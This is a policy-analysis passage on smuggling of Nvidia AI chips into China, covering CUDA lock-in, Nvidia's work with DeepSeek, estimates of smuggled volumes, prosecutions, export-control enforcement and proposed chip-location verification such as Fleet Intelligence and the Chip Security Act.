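### Why developers trained on CUDA keep wanting Nvidia chips

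These developers learn CUDA, the software that lets programmers use Nvidia's chips for general calculations instead of drawing images. Nvidia introduced it in 2006 and gives it away. It works on the company's gaming cards as well as its data center chips, but not on other companies' chips.

Suppose a programmer wants to add two lists of a million numbers. An ordinary processor works through the lists a few pairs at a time. With CUDA, the programmer writes a short function called a kernel that adds one pair, and an Nvidia chip runs a million copies of it, thousands at once.

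Writing a kernel like that is easy, but making a complicated one fast is hard. A chip often spends more time fetching numbers from memory than calculating with them, so the programmer has to arrange the data to suit a particular chip. Nvidia's engineers have done much of this work in free libraries for multiplying matrices, running neural networks and passing results between chips. A company that switches away from Nvidia's chips has to replace these libraries as well as rewrite its own code.

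How much work it takes to switch to another brand of chip depends on what the company does. Most AI developers never write a kernel. They use PyTorch, a free framework that calls Nvidia's libraries for them. PyTorch also supports other chips, including AMD's through ROCm, AMD's alternative to CUDA. Running a finished model on a new brand of chip can therefore be fairly simple. Training a large model is harder because it uses thousands of chips for weeks, and a small fault or a slow connection can waste millions of dollars.

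None of this depends on whether a chip entered China legally. Code that a student wrote on a gaming card from a Shanghai shop will usually run on a smuggled H100. A company that knows CUDA therefore has a reason to pay extra for a smuggled Nvidia chip, up to the cost of switching. If moving to a Chinese chip that is otherwise just as good would cost $5 million in engineers' time, the extra it should be willing to pay is

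$5,000,000 ÷ 1,000 chips = $5,000 per chip

$5,000,000 ÷ 100,000 chips = $50 per chip

A larger company would have more code to move off CUDA, but the cost of moving it would probably not rise in proportion to the number of chips the company uses. CUDA should therefore tie smaller companies to Nvidia more tightly than large ones such as Alibaba, which also designs its own chips.

### Nvidia's technical support to DeepSeek

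The House Select Committee on China obtained records from Nvidia about the chipmaker's work with DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and followed it a month later with R1, a model built on V3 that works through problems step by step. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, described the records in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on January 28, 2026 (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

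Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia's technology development staff helped DeepSeek train its models much more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware." He also quoted an internal Nvidia report on how little H800 time V3 needed for its full training. In his view, Nvidia's help undermined the controls by letting DeepSeek nearly match the performance of the best American models with a chip that had deliberately slower links.

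Both quotations also match DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 nearly word for word, so Nvidia's staff may have been repeating DeepSeek's description of its own work. The quotations are good evidence that Nvidia followed DeepSeek's results closely, but poor evidence of what Nvidia's engineers contributed. Moolenaar described the help as extensive but gave no examples of code they wrote or problems they solved.

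His other points mainly concern Nvidia's use of DeepSeek's models. Nvidia proposed offering DeepSeek as a "NIM," a ready-made package that lets a business install a model on Nvidia hardware, and publicly released R1 in that form in January 2025. Nvidia's engineers also used R1 to write kernels automatically, which the company described on its blog that February. This work made DeepSeek's models easier for others to adopt, but it didn't give DeepSeek any computing power.

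The letter doesn't give a date for Nvidia's help. If the help contributed to V3, it must have come before December 2024, most likely earlier that year. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until the rules changed in the fall of 2023, and buyers could keep the ones they had. Helping a customer use a legally exported chip is generally legal, but it could break the law if the engineers handed over controlled technology, such as how to make the chip, or knew that the chips they were working on had entered China illegally.

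Moolenaar did not name any law that Nvidia had broken. He acknowledged that, at the time, DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist and there was no public sign that it was a military contractor. He repeated his committee's earlier finding that DeepSeek runs on restricted Nvidia chips, but did not claim that Nvidia's engineers had worked on those chips. Based on the public evidence, the support was therefore probably lawful.

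Moolenaar quoted Nvidia as explaining that it worked with DeepSeek "to promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel and improve NVIDIA's products." The flywheel is the idea that more developers produce better software for Nvidia's chips, which then attracts more developers. Huang said in July 2025 that "we don't have to worry" about military use, and Nvidia has since argued that it would not be sensible for China's military to depend on American technology.

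Moolenaar cited reports that Chinese military hospitals and mobilization planners had begun using DeepSeek's models. The models are free to download, so the military could have gotten them without DeepSeek's involvement, and Nvidia could not have foreseen this by checking its customer more carefully. That supports Nvidia's defense of its conduct, but also Moolenaar's broader argument that a promise of civilian use means little when the customer gives its product to everyone.

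Technical advice can also make up for missing chips. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s. If an outside engineer's advice had shortened the job by 10 percent, those chips would have done the work of

2,048 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 2,280 chips.

The advice would have been worth about 230 extra H800s, and no export license would have counted them.

### Whether promotion sustains demand for smuggled chips

Chinese buyers want chips they can't legally get. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) quotes traders who said demand was shifting to the B200, at more than 3 million yuan (about $420,000) for an eight-chip server. Even without promotion, buyers have a good reason to want Nvidia's chips, because they are better. David Feith, a former official on Trump's National Security Council, told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading chips are five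 to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. His written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026), adds that Huawei's newest chip still trailed Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

AMD's MI325X has a higher TPP and more memory than Nvidia's H100, but it doesn't run Nvidia's CUDA software. The chips that prosecutors have named in the Hao Global, Janford, Earthmade and Super Micro cases are all Nvidia's. This suggests that software matters to smugglers' customers, though Nvidia also sells far more chips than AMD, so its products are easier to find and repair.

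Even if CUDA sustains demand, Nvidia's current work in China may not add much to it. Developers all over the world use CUDA, and Chinese students could still learn it online if Nvidia closed all its offices there. Closing them would mostly affect companies that need help with difficult problems. Nobody appears to have measured how visits, courses or startup programs affect black-market demand, so the effect is plausible but unproven.

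### Permitted products and partners as cover

Nvidia based the H20 on the same design as the H100, and servers containing either chip look similar. A data center with a legal supply of H20s could mix in some H100 servers without a visitor noticing. A technician who maintains H20s would also have a legitimate reason to keep parts that might fit an H100.

There is no public evidence that smugglers have relied on Nvidia's permitted sales. The false shipping papers and labels described in the Houston cases did not depend on those sales.

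The evidence about partners is somewhat stronger. Megaspeed remained an official Nvidia Cloud Partner after Nvidia banned sales to it. That status could have reassured a bank or server maker that might otherwise have asked questions, although nobody has shown that any bank or server maker relied on it. Megaspeed was also a partner in Singapore, so Nvidia would not have ended the partnership by leaving China. To do that, it would have needed to review its partners in other countries.

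### Repair shops, resellers and Nvidia's refusal of support

About a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced Nvidia chips by July 2025, BNN Bloomberg reported, citing two of them in Shenzhen. They mostly repaired H100s. The United States had barred that chip from China in September 2022, before it went on sale, so almost every H100 there must have arrived illegally. They also repaired the older A100, which had been sold legally for more than two years.

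One of the two repair businesses had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it turned to AI chips in late 2024. It could repair up to 500 AI chips a month and had a room for testing 256 servers at once. The other had switched from renting out chips to repairing them, and could repair up to 200 a month. Together they could repair at most 8,400 chips a year. They replace fans and broken parts, test software, and diagnose faults in memory and circuit boards.

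Buying, selling and repairing these chips is legal in China, though everyone in the trade who spoke to BNN Bloomberg wanted to remain anonymous. Public tenders show that the Chinese government and military have bought barred Nvidia chips too.

The first shop charges $1,400 to $2,800 per repair, or 6 to 12 percent of the $22,500 that Hsu paid for a new H100. A chip typically runs for two to five years before it needs a repair, and some in China have run around the clock for years. At these prices an owner would almost always repair a chip rather than replace it, so the shops can keep smuggled chips working long after they would otherwise have been discarded.

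Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in China. Elsewhere, it usually replaces defective chips under a warranty that normally lasts three years. An Nvidia spokesperson said using restricted products without approved hardware, software and technical support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically." But the repair trade shows that smuggled chips are still useful without Nvidia's support, though they cost more to own.

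The independent shops don't depend on Nvidia's offices in China and would probably get more business if Nvidia left. Nvidia's software is more likely than its offices to help the owner of a smuggled H100, because the owner can download the same free drivers and libraries as anyone else. Any work Nvidia did to help DeepSeek use its H800s could also have benefited owners of H100s, since the two chips share a design. It is unknown how often improvements made for Chinese customers have spread in this way.

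Software support could also help enforce export controls. But Fleet Intelligence, the anti-smuggling software that Huang mentioned to the Senate, is optional, and a smuggler's customer has no reason to install it. Nvidia could instead refuse updates to any chip that didn't report its location, but honest customers might object, and Chinese regulators have already questioned the company about alleged security risks in the H20.

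### Revenue and the incentive to ask questions

Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk," according to the transcript published by Hendrix. China brought in $17 billion, or 13 percent of Nvidia's sales, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. But licensed chip sales to China were a tiny part of Nvidia's revenue by the time the company stopped them in 2026.

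Those figures don't reliably show what Nvidia earns from diverted chips, because it records such sales under the official buyer's country. Lenovo's purchases for Hao Global would have looked like ordinary business with a large server maker. If Nvidia asked fewer questions because it wanted the revenue, it did so mostly when dealing with server makers and with customers in Southeast Asia. It would have the same incentive even if it did no business in China.

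Nvidia may also have less incentive to accept the orders than their size suggests. Demand for its best chips has exceeded supply for most of the time since 2023, so it could usually have sold the chips from a rejected order to someone else. A small reseller can't replace a lost customer as easily, and a salesperson may lose a commission.

Promotion could have given Nvidia a different motive to play down smuggling, since admitting it was widespread might have hurt the company's campaign for access to China. Huang said there was "no evidence" of diversion in May 2025, while he was trying to get the H20 ban lifted. In December 2026, after Nvidia had stopped its licensed sales, he told the Senate he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. The timing fits this suspicion, but the evidence had also changed, since Hsu and Sun had both pleaded guilty by then.

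### What a lawful presence reveals about buyers

One argument for Nvidia and AMD staying in China is that Washington learns who the buyers are when sales are legal. New Matrix, the company with the empty office in Beijing, needed US approval to handle H200s, so reporters had a name to investigate. Hsu's plea agreement does not name the two Chinese companies that paid Hao Global.

Local staff could also hear about smuggled chips from customers and suppliers, but there is no public example of Nvidia's employees in China alerting the US government to them. One of the Shenzhen repair shops advertised its test room on social media, and Nvidia has an office in Shenzhen, but Huang said two months before the shops made the news that he knew of no diversion. Employees who reported customers might lose those customers and get into trouble with the Chinese authorities. Without some duty to report, the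 company's presence gives the US government much less information than it could.

### Dependence as leverage

Huang's argument that the world's AI should run on American technology is partly about influence. If Chinese companies depend on Nvidia, the US government can threaten to cut them off during a dispute. Those companies would also have less reason to pay to develop Chinese alternatives.

The threat applies only to future supplies, since chips already in China would keep working. It also becomes less useful each time Washington carries it out. After the H20 ban of April 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip even once it was legal again. When Huang got his job back in November 2026, the state-backed Global Times warned readers not to expect looser restrictions and urged more self-reliance, AsiaOne reported.

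Feith thinks China would pursue self-reliance whatever Washington did. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable US export controls, and its drive for independence in chips began before the recent controls. That weakens the claim that controls caused the drive, though they may have sped it up. He also argues that US market share in China is the wrong measure of success, because selling more chips there helps Chinese companies train better models and compete with American cloud services in other countries.

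### Market shares and the risk of helping Huawei

Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market kept falling in 2026. Huang says it was about 95 percent before the controls, according to AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* reports the figures for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports those for the first half of 2026. Both articles draw on reports by IDC, a market research firm, that Reuters obtained.

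| Supplier | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55 percent (about 2.2 million chips) | 34 percent (678,000) |
| AMD | 4 percent (about 160,000) | Not published |
| All Chinese companies | 41 percent (1.65 million) | At least 47 percent |
| Huawei alone | The largest Chinese supplier | 28 percent (572,000) |

The 47 percent covers only Huawei and the four next-largest Chinese suppliers that TechNode lists, so the full Chinese share was higher. Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nvidia kept up its visits and its large Chinese workforce throughout this decline, so promotion evidently could not make up for both governments' opposition.

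凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not say whether its count of 678,000 Nvidia chips included the B200 and B300, which Nvidia can't legally sell in China. Licensed sales can explain only a small part of the total. They were below 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, and Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, so they came to less than $1 billion. Even at $12,000 each, the lowest reported price of an H20, that would buy at most about 80,000 chips. The rest may be weaker products that need no license, stock that companies had bought earlier, or smuggled chips.

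Huang has often complained that US policy forces Nvidia to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei, according to 凤凰网. Huawei's growth makes that concern reasonable, but chip counts overstate how far it has caught up. Feith cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington research institute, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from American companies. If Huawei kept shipping chips in China at its early 2026 rate, it would deliver about 1.14 million that year. Based on the institute's estimates, each would have between an eighteenth and a seventh of the power of a B300.

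Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia for the hardest work, as the title of Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) indicates. Huawei probably can't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's soon, so Nvidia's withdrawal would do more to create a shortage in China than to raise Huawei's output this year. Over a longer period, it could help Huawei a good deal, because guaranteed customers would pay for new factories and developers who rewrote their code for Huawei's chips would have little reason to switch back.

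## How many chips leak and how much enforcement can catch

Nobody knows exactly how many controlled chips have reached China. The main estimates run to several hundred thousand by the end of 2025, many more than the prosecuted cases account for, but they all depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a small budget for finding those chips. Researchers and members of Congress have proposed better ways to track them, but most of the proposals cover exports and would not have applied when Lenovo sold its boards to Hao Global.

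### How researchers estimate smuggling

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after BIS tightened the controls in October 2023. That month the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, thought the trade was still small but expected it to grow. It guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would enter China that year (CNAS 2023). Gregory Allen told a House committee in 2025 that, according to his industry sources, large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024. In 2024 journalists interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

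CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a plausible value for each unknown, calculates the total and repeats this thousands of times. The model includes two smuggling routes. Shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries, and cloud companies set up as fronts buy large numbers there and send some of them on to China. Neither route begins with a purchase inside the United States, so the estimate leaves out chips bought by front companies like Hao Global.

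CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called that data patchy and likely unreliable, and sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

The most detailed estimate so far is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, and it is 90 percent confident that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so a B200 counts as roughly two and a half.

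Epoch AI gets there in two ways. One begins with known cases of diversion, discounts them for allegations that may be false, and then scales them up for cases nobody has found. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI puts at anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25. Suppose that 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China:

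130,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 160,000

130,000 ÷ 0.25 = 520,000

130,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1,300,000

Those results are close to Epoch AI's own range for this method, which is 180,000 to 1.6 million with a median of about 530,000. The 25 percent figure comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because no better evidence on chips was available.

The other way to estimate smuggling is to start from sales in China, where selling the chips is legal and traders talk to reporters. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Middle values of 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each give 117,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total to about 143,000. But the lowest values give fewer than 8,000 chips and the highest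 give 1.8 million.

The Financial Times figure of $1 billion in smuggled Nvidia chips over three months of 2025 is this second kind of evidence. The newspaper's reporters saw pictures of packaged and installed servers and found restricted chips sold openly on Chinese social media. One distributor compared the trade to "a seafood market," according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Epoch AI converts the sum to about 24,000 chips. The newspaper presented its figure as a minimum, and the figure covers an unusual period when Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the H20.

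A newer method doesn't require guessing how much smuggling is detected. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, because a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs but has less reason to hide servers from Chinese customs. At the $281,000 that Earthmade allegedly paid per server, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 11,400 servers, or 91,000 chips. But the two countries may classify or value goods differently, and some of the servers may hold no controlled chips. The method also misses chips smuggled by other routes.

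| Estimate | Period and scope | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 | 103,000, in Epoch AI's conversion |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025, minimum | 24,000, in Epoch AI's conversion | 44,000 |
| Juniewicz | 2024 and 2025, Malaysia only | About 91,000, if all the missing servers held eight controlled chips | Not published |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 |

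The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are accurate. Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers from CNAS, and both relied on much of the same journalism.

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a later report in The Information, in which two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, said she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. If true, those shipments alone would be half of Epoch AI's total. It is unclear how much they overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases, and no court has tested the claim.

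Counts that rely only on documents are far smaller than Epoch AI's figure of hundreds of thousands of chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in about six months of purchasing records from Chinese universities and research institutions. It also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These chips are much better documented than Epoch AI's, but C4ADS thinks its numbers almost certainly understate the trade.

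### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added up four sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies rent | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
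| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |

A colleague who worked separately, from what it would take to train and run China's AI models, also arrived at about 2.8 million.

Smuggled chips make up about 16 percent of ChinaTalk's total. Epoch AI puts the share at roughly a third, partly because its smuggling estimate is higher and partly because it leaves out chips rented abroad. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate of 452,000 with Epoch AI's 660,000 raises the share to 22 percent, or 33 percent without the rentals. By either estimate, Chinese companies probably got more computing power by renting than by smuggling. Grunewald thinks the two together make up almost half of China's computing power.

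The Super Micro indictment alone raised the ChinaTalk model's estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000.

### What the prosecuted cases add up to

The US cases account for only a small part of the estimated trade:

| Case | Chips that may have reached China | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 to 2,200 | Guilty plea |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | Indictment |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | Complaint, as Epoch AI reads it |
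| Earthmade Computer | Up to 8,500 | Indictment, at the average server price |
| Super Micro | 14,500 to 80,000 | Indictment and one guilty plea |

Epoch AI takes the lower figure for Hao Global from the plea deal. The higher figure is based on prosecutors' estimate that $50 million worth of chips got through. The upper figure for Super Micro assumes that everything Company-1 bought went to China.

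Together the cases involve between 27,000 and 93,000 chips, or 6 to 20 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000. The four companies located in the United States account for less than 3 percent. This may be because smugglers mostly buy abroad, or because purchases inside the United States are harder to notice, since they produce no export record until the buyer chooses to file one. None of the estimates distinguishes between these explanations.

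Cases are a poor measure of the trade because investigators don't find smuggling at random. Somebody reported the New Jersey warehouse, and Super Micro's compliance staff had become suspicious of a customer that was spending billions. A buyer who orders 50 servers, pays from an American account and stays quiet may never be noticed. Prosecutors also need a defendant they can reach and evidence of what that person knew, so they tend to charge what they can prove, which may be much less than what happened.

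Counts of known cases also miss a good deal of smuggling because charges can come long after the exports. Epoch AI's list from April 2026 doesn't include Earthmade, whose alleged exports reportedly ended in 2024, because prosecutors didn't indict its owner until September 2026. The number of indictments may therefore keep rising for years even if smuggling falls.

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's total of known cases. Prosecutors haven't charged Megaspeed, and the company denies smuggling, so the model includes the possibility that it diverted no chips.

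Seizures are smaller still. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers announced that they had stopped 72 servers, declared as computer parts, at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The servers were worth about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). At the rate the Financial Times reported for 2025, smugglers moved that much in little more than a day.

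### BIS's budget, officers and penalties

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025 for everything it does, from reviewing licenses to enforcing controls on Russia. About $55 million of its budget goes to export enforcement. CNAS estimates that the smugglers in just three reported cases made about $140 million in profit.

*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Congress approved another $44 million in funding, and that the administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which would double the export-control workforce. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap, partly because BIS's technology is outdated.

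BIS also stations export control officers abroad, who visit foreign buyers. Congress has provided for new ones in Taiwan and Finland. There appears to be no current public count of how many sites with AI chips they inspect each year, so it is hard to say how likely a foreign buyer is to get a visit. These officers wouldn't visit a buyer in Texas, and agents inside the United States generally need a lead before they act.

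BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the year to May 2026. Most of that came from two cases that did not involve AI chips. Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, paid $252 million for shipping $126 million of it to China through a South Korean subsidiary. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay BIS $95 million.

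A fine of twice the value of the goods is a serious threat to a company like Lenovo or Super Micro, but not to a front company, which has few assets to seize and can close. Large penalties are therefore most useful for making established sellers careful.

### Official criticism of Nvidia's checks

US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence on smuggling, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026). The article came out on October 2, a day after Bloomberg published a long investigation of the smuggling cases.

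The audit of Megaspeed is the clearest example of such a gap. Nvidia carried it out at the US government's request and at first found only about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Jensen Huang has said Nvidia "counted every one." Nvidia hasn't published the count that would show which claim is right.

Nvidia also vouched for companies that later came under suspicion. Aperia, a Singapore company, was one of Nvidia's first official Cloud Partners in Southeast Asia, and Megaspeed later became a Cloud Partner too. Aperia's chief executive is accused in Singapore of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. Grunewald sees a pattern in which a little-known company orders far more chips than it has any clear use for and gets them anyway.

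Nvidia may sometimes have visited customers for reasons other than checking compliance with export controls. A broker who called himself William told The Information that his $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker was big enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia's staff, who wanted to make sure the expensive equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts the 2,400 chips in that order as smuggled. William's account is a smuggler's, so it may not be reliable.

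Nvidia replies that its diligence has led to prosecutions, as in the Thai order for 750 servers. A spokesperson told Gerut that the enforcement mechanisms were "rigorous and effective." Nvidia's critics have mostly described its sales abroad. There is less diligence to examine in its domestic sales, because Nvidia mostly leaves vetting the buyer to the server maker.

### Customer checks, auditors and rewards for informants

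Nearly eight weeks passed between Hao Global's first shipment in November 2024 and its deposit on a second, much larger order. A remedy that took a few weeks to work would have been too late for the first order but could have stopped the second.

Stronger know-your-customer (KYC) checks could have stopped both. Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters use specialized software to search corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies. An ownership search might have found nothing against Hao Global, whose owner ran it himself, but checking its office, which was vacant, and its business history, which included ten idle years, would have been enough. Lenovo could have made these checks voluntarily, but a rule for exporters would not have required it to, so Congress would probably have to extend the duty to domestic sellers of large orders.

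Ownership searches matter more for domestic buyers with Chinese owners. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that at least two of Nvidia's California customers fit this description. Selling to them is generally legal as long as the chips stay in the United States, and Chinese ownership is not evidence of diversion. But a seller that knows about the ownership can ask where the servers will run.

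Another simple check is whether the buyer has enough electricity to run the servers. Grunewald cites reports that OBON, a Bangkok firm, received the roughly $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, in a country with only a few hundred. A seller can likewise compare the power an order needs with the supply at a warehouse in Texas.

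Outside auditors would check whether the seller had done all this. BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors, though Avellar and Grunewald recommend one. An auditor reading Lenovo's file on Hao Global could have asked why a company with no recent business was buying thousands of chips. But an audit usually covers a past period, so it might have come after Hsu had finished buying. The choice of auditor also matters, since prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants found a "friendly" one.

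CNAS also proposes rewarding informants, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does when it pays people who report fraud a share of the resulting penalty, between 10 and 30 percent. For a penalty the size of Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million. Rewards would work for domestic sales without placing any new duty on sellers. Freight handlers, warehouse workers and bank staff see things that compliance officers don't, and the Houston investigation depended on somebody who came forward without a reward. Senators from both parties introduced a bill to create such a program in April 2025, but it doesn't appear to have become law.

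### A registry of chips, inspections and return requests

A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS run one for exported chips, and CNAS wants exporters and later owners to notify BIS of each transfer. To help with domestic sales, a registry would have to start at the first sale in the United States. BIS has no jurisdiction over those sales, so this too would probably need a new law.

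With such a registry, Hsu would have had to name a site for his 480 H100s. He could have lied to the government, as he did to Lenovo, but officials could have visited the address. Little evidence ties his purchases to the relabeled pallets in New Jersey, and a registry would have let agents look up the last registered owner from the serial numbers. The drawback is that the government would hold a database of who owns how much computing power, information that companies would want to keep from rivals and hackers.

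Inspections are the most direct check, but they are expensive, and Avellar and Grunewald would keep them for risky buyers. After the staged displays in the Super Micro case, they suggest that inspectors test whether machines work and look for tampered stickers. In December 2024, a year before the Commerce Department's visit, The Information had already reported that smugglers were using this trick, copying the serial numbers of servers they had sent to China onto other machines. A powered-on chip can prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

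A cheaper option than sending inspectors is to have owners send in their chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an embassy abroad or, for a domestic buyer, presumably to a BIS field office. An owner whose chips were in Shenzhen would struggle to meet the deadline. A request to Hao Global in December 2024 would have exposed it a month before the second order. Data centers already replace broken chips, about 0.45 percent a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, so a few more removals would add little burden.

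### Locating a chip from the delay of its replies

Delay-based location uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. The signal has to go both ways, so

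greatest possible distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. The signature prevents another device from replying in the chip's place.

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one establishes very little because networks are noisy, cables rarely run straight, and the computer around the chip adds its own delays. A chip that really is in Kuala Lumpur may sometimes take 40 milliseconds to answer. If the inspector sets a generous time limit to avoid false alarms, a chip smuggled farther away can still answer in time. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each millisecond of slack allows for about 100 kilometers of additional fiber between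 the inspector and the chip. In their simulation of an ordinary 5G connection, the slack was 39 milliseconds, enough for a chip nearly 4,000 kilometers away to pass.

The proposed remedy is to build a 5G radio into the chip's package and put a special cell at each data center. In simulation, this cut the timing slack to 2.6 milliseconds. It would need new hardware, so it would not help with chips already in use. Dense networks of landmarks near risky countries are a more practical start, though an attacker who took over a landmark could fake its measurements.

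Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip's built-in software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia takes in $12.5 million every quarter of an hour. A rough version already works on the H100.

The method can't locate a chip that is boxed or switched off. Hao Global's boards were in that state from North Carolina to Hong Kong, so landmarks would not have tracked them, and their new owners could then have kept them off the internet. A seller or BIS would have noticed only that 480 chips had never reported from anywhere in the United States. Honest buyers also leave chips in boxes while they wait for power, so missing reports are a reason to call or visit, not proof of smuggling. They would probably have been enough reason to delay the second order.

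### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built location checks into Fleet Intelligence, its software for managing large numbers of chips. The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and was due to appear first on Blackwell chips.

The software is optional, and an operator can disable or remove it. An honest operator can use it to show that its chips are where they should be and to notice if any go missing. Sellers could make the software harder to avoid by requiring it as a condition of sale or warranty for large orders. Hsu agreed to everything else Lenovo asked, so he would no doubt have agreed to this too. But Lenovo could have checked from its own offices whether he was keeping the promise, which it could not do with a signed certificate.

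### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report from December 8, lists it among three export control bills in the House's annual defense bill. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days, but they would still need the president's signature to become law.

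The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on controlled chips that go abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable," but it doesn't have to be delay-based. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as options, and Commerce would choose. Company statements would add little, since the criminal cases include many false ones.

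Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections. Rehman argues that they should be random or at very short notice, because a smuggler who knows the date can prepare. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the Super Micro allegations support this point. Commerce could fix the problem in its own rules without a change to the bill.

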